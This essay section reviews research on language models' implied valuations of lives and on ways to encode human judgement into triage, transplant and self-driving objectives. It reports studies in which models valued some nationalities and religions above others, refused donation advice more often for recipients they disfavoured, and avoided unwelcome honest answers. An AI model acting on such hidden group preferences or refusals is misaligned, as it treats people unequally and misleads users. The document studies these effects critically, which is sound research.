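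One result in the rerun suggests that wording matters a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among the categories of immigrants and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although the two phrases describe the same people. The model seems to have responded at least partly to whether a phrase sounded sympathetic or hostile, and a fitted curve cannot distinguish that from a view about whose life counts for more.

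Researchers had already found this sort of problem with questionnaires. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models' measured opinions and personalities shifted with the language of the prompt, the permitted answer format and the order of the questions. Pairwise choices were supposed to be more stable than questionnaire answers.

Whatever they measure, these preferences also appear in models other than GPT-4o. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of experiments on seven recent models, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

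### The same lives in a news article and a Reddit post

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the preferences stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs drawn from 50 outcomes. The model had to choose between the two outcomes either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. It could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before it answered. Each model made 122,500 choices.

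The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For instance, models generally ranked saving a life above receiving money, whatever they were writing. The order was less stable within each type of outcome.

| Type of outcome | Average correlation between contexts | Correlation for the two least similar contexts |
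|---|---|---|
| Human lives, by region | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The AI's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| AI systems gaining resources | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |

(All figures are averages over the five models.)

Rankings of human lives varied most across contexts, though the models differed a lot. The correlation between rankings in the two least similar contexts was 0.42 for Qwen3 and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's ranking of regions was stable, but some of its other comparisons were not. When it wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

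Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. When they compared human lives with sums of money, the ratio was 1.89. A model's choices might therefore imply that a life is worth $1 million in one context and nearly $2 million in another.

These rates are defined slightly differently from those in *Utility Engineering*. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's utility by another's, while Mazeika and colleagues look for the numbers of people at which two outcomes have equal utility. Dividing by a utility close to zero gives very large ratios, which probably explains why the rates for a tenth of the pairs changed by a factor of roughly 22 or more. Noise would also make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest even if context had no effect.

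A separate experiment gives better evidence that the effect of context is more than noise. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries on questions such as which has a more interesting culture. Changing the writing task produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of the comparisons, compared with 10% for rephrasing the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

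Asking the bare question, with no task attached, produced rankings that were among the most unusual. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit post gave rankings further from those in the other contexts. Few people who use a model in their work would ask a question that way, though earlier researchers had treated the bare question as a neutral measurement.

### Will a model work harder for the lives it prefers?

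People usually put more effort into getting what they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They first used the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to estimate the utility each assigned to various religions, nationalities, animals and policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the estimates, so the preferences were consistent.

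The models then wrote texts for competitions in which, according to the prompts, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won, such as saving 1,000 people of one nationality. For each task, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. The 8,400 pairs consisted of essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

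| First text | Second text | First text judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is a "world-class" writer | Told it is a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, such as bioweapons research | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

(The percentages leave out ties.)

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the simplest explanations for the first, that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. Larger gaps in utility had no more effect than small ones. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

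A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same competition did make the models' work worse, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a fair answer, but companies train models specifically to avoid helping with harm and presumably don't train them to write better essays for one nationality. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models because of cost.

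A preference can affect more than how hard a model works. A model that sorts patients chooses between them, and it could consistently favour one group while putting equal effort into every case.

### When preferences reach advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute directly compared models' advice with their effort on tasks. They measured how five unnamed models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models where a user should donate and gave them tasks that would supposedly earn money for one recipient.

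The models' advice closely matched their preferences. The ranking of recipients by how often a model recommended them correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its preference ranking. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to advise on donations to recipients they ranked lower, so a user could be refused because of a model's preference without knowing it.

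Performance on tasks hardly changed. On a reading test, two models did slightly better when a preferred recipient stood to gain, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. The larger of the two improvements was from 88.9% correct for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks, which involved searching the web or solving security puzzles, but they warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

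The strong result for advice is less surprising given that asking a model which organisation it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The donation prompt included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. A model might also recommend an organisation because it judges that the money would do more good there, which is what a user would want.

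*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. This conflicts with the null results on effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference tests than in strategic games.

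Models have some preferences that guide choices with consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out whichever task they picked. Most chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. But these preferences concern the model's own work and don't show that a model would pass over a patient because of their nationality.

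### What follows for triage and driving

A model that advises one patient at a time has no obvious need for an exchange rate between lives. The cost ratios Yamin and colleagues recovered compare two errors about the same patient, not two patients. A biased model could still use different thresholds for different groups, though the small test of ChatGPT Health showed no clear sign of this for race or sex.

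The risk is greater when a model ranks several patients for one bed, because it is choosing between people whose records may state their race, religion or nationality. The donation results give some reason to expect preferences to appear in such rankings. The kidney studies came closest to testing this, but their patients differed in age, habits and dependents.

The published rates matter less for driving, because a planner that adds up collision risks has no information about anyone's religion or nationality. European rules would also forbid it to use such information in an unavoidable crash. A vision-language model that helps set a car's reward could respond to visible features such as age or skin colour, but none of these studies tested models on pictures of people in traffic.

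None of these studies asked a model which of two patients with the same medical record but different nationalities should have the last intensive-care bed. A hospital could run that test before buying a system. The test would need to use the same prompt, reasoning setting and record format that the hospital's doctors would use, because Trhlik and colleagues found that preferences measured in one task may not hold in another. It should also include patients with nearly equal medical needs, because a mild preference for one nationality would rarely outweigh a large difference in urgency but could decide every close case.

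## Can human judgement be built into the objective?

A hospital that disliked the results of such a test could give its system different priorities by stating them in the prompt, as Yamin and colleagues did with cost ratios, or by training a model on human decisions, as Dickerson and colleagues did with kidney choices. Other researchers have tried to put people's judgements into the objective itself. Their methods differ in what they ask people and in how much of the decision depends on the answers.

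### A vote on every crash

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the Moral Machine's original purpose as purely descriptive. But he and some of his co-authors also helped design a system that would use visitors' answers to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built it from 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017).

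They described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors would die. For each visitor, they then fitted 23 weights, *β*, so that the chance of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *z* was:

*P* = Φ(*β*₁(*x*₁ − *z*₁) + … + *β*₂₃(*x*₂₃ − *z*₂₃))

Φ is the same function Mazeika and colleagues used to turn differences in utility into probabilities. The researchers averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one set. A car facing several possible crashes would score each outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. The team proved that most common voting rules, applied to this averaged model, would select the same outcome, so nobody has to decide which of those rules is best.

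Averaging the visitors' individual models loses little, since the averaged model agreed with a vote among them in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. The tests don't show that the individual models were right about the visitors, who gave only about 14 answers each. Many different sets of 23 weights will usually fit so few answers equally well. In a simpler simulation with ten weights per person, the fitted models chose the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers each and 92.4% after 100.

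Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two outcomes differ by one unit of a single feature. Three visitors each prefer the first outcome 69% of the time, which gives each a weight of 0.5, and a fourth prefers the second outcome 98% of the time, which gives a weight of −2. The average is −0.125, so the car chooses the second outcome. The fourth visitor outweighs the other three because they answer more consistently, even though they don't necessarily care more.

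Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote to apply only to dilemmas that a car had no technical way to avoid and the law did not settle. They acknowledge that their data include contentious features, such as sex and profession, and leave out probabilities and degrees of injury. The system therefore cannot help decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

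Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public judgement a narrower role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that produce the most transplants. When several sets of swaps produce equally many, the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. The researchers used people's preferences to choose instead.

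The researchers began by asking 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not count. Age was mentioned 80 times as a fact that should count and 10 times as one that should not, though the researchers had given it as an example, which probably raised its total. The corresponding figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. They kept these three facts. Another 289 people then judged every pairing of the eight patients that Dickerson and colleagues later showed to language models.

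The team used these 8,092 choices to estimate a score *p* for each patient with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores. In this model, the chance that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 0.103 |
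| 70, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 0.070 |
| 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

In simulations of five years of exchanges, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, so a rule that only breaks ties can greatly change those patients' chance of a transplant.

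A score of 0.236 means that people choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time, not that the first patient's life is worth four of the second's. Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches barely changed. They had never asked anyone whether to save two patients of one kind or three of another, so they did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their method therefore needs only a ranking of patients, which people's choices can support much better than a claim about how many lives of one kind are worth one of another.

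### Asking about results instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends. They asked 26 members of academic communities to compare possible results for the whole US heart transplant system. In one comparison, the second option offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged areas.

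Each answer rules out some weights. In a simplified case with two aims, the first has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*. If a person chooses option B, which is better by 0.3 on the first aim and worse by 0.1 on the second, then 0.3*w* > 0.1(1 − *w*), so *w* is above 0.25. The program chose each new question based on the earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person.

The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of six results. The researchers chose this form because they proved that if the only assumption is that more of a good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of aims.

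The weights predicted 75.8% of participants' answers to ten further questions each, or 80.0% excluding choices that participants said were too close to call. Many of the errors were small, and counting misses of no more than 0.1 in utility as correct raised accuracy on the clear choices to 93.6%. Language models that also saw participants' written explanations did no better. For the 13 people who wrote any, the best language model predicted 79.2% of answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum.

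The researchers averaged everyone's weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly. They compared it with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The test used records from April to December 2019.

| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Largest gain first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
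| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
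| Overall utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The trained policy achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could have reached, compared with 66% for the current policy. But the simple rule achieved about 92% of the same improvement without a survey. The survey mostly added a better chance for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients, in exchange for slightly fewer years of life.

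The years gained are also projections, and the UK liver score has shown that survival predictions can badly distort allocation. The 26 participants disagreed considerably about how much weight to give waiting-list survival (mean 0.28, standard deviation 0.20), so a different group might well have produced a noticeably different policy.

### Matching a particular medic

The US military research agency DARPA started from the fact that trusted experts disagree. Its In the Moment programme, announced in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), set out to build systems for battlefield triage that decide as a chosen person would. The idea came partly from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers accept a computer's line if it falls within the range of the radiologists' lines.

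Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios for this programme and labelled the choices by six attributes (*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, 2024). One was moral desert, the tendency to favour patients with more moral merit. The researchers told each model to favour or disfavour an attribute and combined ten of its responses. For the best model, a version of Llama 2, the share of choices that fitted the instruction rose from about 50% to at least 83%. Falcon ended at only 47% when told to favour an attribute and 49% when told to disfavour it. Both models are now old, and the researchers designed the labels to be obvious.

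In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, and the thief's injuries are worse. The language model initially chose to treat the thief, but it chose the other patient after being instructed to value moral desert highly.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later design in which the language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, instead of choosing between the options. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) puts targets on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a medic's answers to test questions give a target of 0.9 for merit. If treating the thief first rates 0.1 and treating the other patient first rates 0.8, the system chooses to treat the other patient first. With merit as the only attribute, the severity of the thief's injuries matters only if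 it affects those ratings.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured how much each person favoured blameless patients, members of their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with current ones. Participants then rated AI decision-makers whose preferences matched theirs to different degrees. They trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

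Participants who had to delegate to either a matched or an unmatched system chose the matched one 85% of the time. That is the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, defines trust as this willingness to delegate. British and American scientists ran further trials with military medics in October 2025, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*.

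The delegation result is good evidence that medics prefer a system that decides as they would, but it is no evidence that the decisions are right. A system matched to a medic who favours their own unit will favour that unit too. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated, so a system that matched this medic perfectly could make unlawful decisions.

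### Training on a theory

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) took two utility functions from economics, calculated the best moves under each in simple games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on those moves and the reasoning behind them, rather than on people's choices. One version of the model maximised its own payoff. The other's choices also depended on what would happen if everybody acted the same way, an idea taken from Kant.

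In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 5. A selfish player with a cooperative partner takes the 5. A player who gives weight *κ* to the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone did the same values exploitation at 5(1 − *κ*) + 1*κ*, because everyone would get 1 if nobody cooperated. Cooperation is worth 3 whatever *κ* is, so this player prefers it when *κ* exceeds 0.5. A designer can therefore set the strength of the moral motive with a single number, *κ*.

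The researchers then gave both versions dilemmas about self-driving cars, which their training had not included. Both said that a car should save the greater number of lives. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk inside it, while the Kantian version's answer stayed the same. The people surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues had also approved of such cars but been reluctant to buy them. On this question the Kantian version was more consistent than people and therefore less like them. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the designer wanted to imitate human behaviour or improve on it.

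### Is a moral judgement a weighted sum?

The voting and heart transplant systems assume that people add up fixed weights. To find out how people reason, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Every participant judged the same two pairs of patients, taken from Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, and explained their choices.

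Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise changed how a fact counted. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said that the suffering would be "enormous" whether one child or two lost a parent, whereas a weighted sum gives the second child as much weight as the first. Others counted waiting time only from about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For some, dependents mattered only if the patient or the children were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another.

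Engineers can build much of human judgement into the objective. They can record whether a patient has dependents instead of how many, or add a term that counts dependents only for young patients. It is harder to model people who ignore small differences. One participant compared patients' years of life first and considered dependents only if the difference was small. A hypothetical rule of this kind would choose the patient who would gain more years if the difference is more than three years, and otherwise the patient who has waited longer.

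| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

A beats B, and B beats C, because in both pairs the years gained are close and the first patient has waited longer. But C beats A, because C would gain four more years. No scoring formula, however complicated, can reproduce these choices, because scores always put the patients in an order. A transplant service needs an order, so it could not follow this rule exactly, and someone who used the rule would probably want to revise it after seeing that its choices form a circle.

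Four participants changed their minds during the interview about which facts should count. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers changed from day to day, and some of that may be noise. But when someone changes their mind after thinking of a new reason, the later opinion may be the better one to build into a system. Most of the surveys allow little time for such thinking. Freedman and colleagues' 289 participants took an average of seven minutes to make their 28 choices.

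Even so, simple sums can predict group choices well. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model in which each attribute multiplies a patient's score by a fixed amount, which is a weighted sum on a logarithmic scale. Being 70 multiplies the score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and past cancer by 0.29. A patient with all three should score about 0.0034, compared with 0.0028 when the score was estimated directly. (The article's table appears to print most of this model's scores beside the wrong patients.) But each attribute had only two values, so the study could not have detected a threshold.

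The interviews are weaker evidence about prediction, because the 20 participants' explanations may not describe how they really chose. They more strongly support the claim that a formula can match someone's choices without using their reasons. This matters to some of the people a system is supposed to represent, including one participant whose worry about AI was that "they don't think like me."

### Whose judgements, and what happens to minorities?

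Averaging many people's answers removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most of them share. If a million people each lean five points too far towards saving executives, their average will also be five points too high.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises the opposite worry, about people who are outnumbered. Suppose 80% of the public cares only about years of life gained and 20% only about years waited. Averaging their preferences gives years gained a weight of 0.8 and years waited a weight of 0.2. When the two groups disagree, the patient who has waited longer is chosen only if their lead in waiting is more than four times the other patient's lead in years gained. If both leads are spread evenly between zero and ten years, the minority gets its way in 12.5% of disagreements, which is less than its 20% share of the public but more than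 under a simple majority vote on each case, where it would always lose.

A service could instead draw one person's judgement at random for each case, so that a minority of 20% would decide about 20% of cases. But two identical pairs of patients could then get different results. Matching each medic's judgement, as In the Moment does, has a similar drawback, because a casualty's place in the queue depends on who is on duty.

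The choice of participants matters as much as the method of averaging. Participants in the studies were website visitors, paid online workers, academics and military medics. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different rules for allocating organs. Doctors know more about patients' chances of survival, but Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much a patient's small children should count.

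### When to filter out a preference

Freedman and colleagues would leave out any attribute that most people consider irrelevant, such as race, so that a system cannot learn to use it directly. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that omitting race is itself an ethical choice, and that the result no longer describes the culture accurately. That is true, and it means the method is not neutral, but it does not show that filtering is wrong. Designers who filter need a reason beyond the data.

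One good reason to leave a preference out of the objective is that people reject it themselves, as many Moral Machine visitors did with social status when a slider let them set how much it should count. Asking people what should count, as well as whom they would choose, can expose such conflicts. But removing an attribute isn't enough. The American hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race and still underestimated Black patients' needs, so designers also have to check who benefits.

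Other preferences are harder to classify. Ethicists disagree about whether giving a patient lower priority because of a past habit is a bias or a fair judgement, and a larger survey would not settle who is right.

### The public, the experts and the law

The main argument for following the public's judgement is that nobody has a better authority to offer. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, while a car or a transplant service has to act now. The public also bears the consequences of these decisions. When experts make them alone, a moral choice can look like a technical one, as the five-year limit in the UK liver score did.

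Legal rules have other advantages. People can know them in advance and challenge them in court, and the rules can protect a minority from the majority's preferences. But legal rules are rarely specific enough to set an objective, as the European rules for automated cars show.

These strengths suggest a division of labour. The law can exclude certain grounds for a decision, the people affected can say how much they value each result, and experts can estimate which policy would achieve it. Noothigattu and colleagues already put legal constraints ahead of the vote, and Zilberstein and colleagues separate the public's choice of goals from the search for a policy. Nobody has tried this full arrangement with real patients or on real roads. Someone would also still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers.

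People may also want a say in individual decisions. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. The second phase of In the Moment has the opposite aim, which Kitware describes as "human-off-the-loop delegation". One participant in the kidney study found it appealing to hand over the decision, because they could follow the computer's choice and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". Another thought the most frightening system would be one that no longer felt any empathy.
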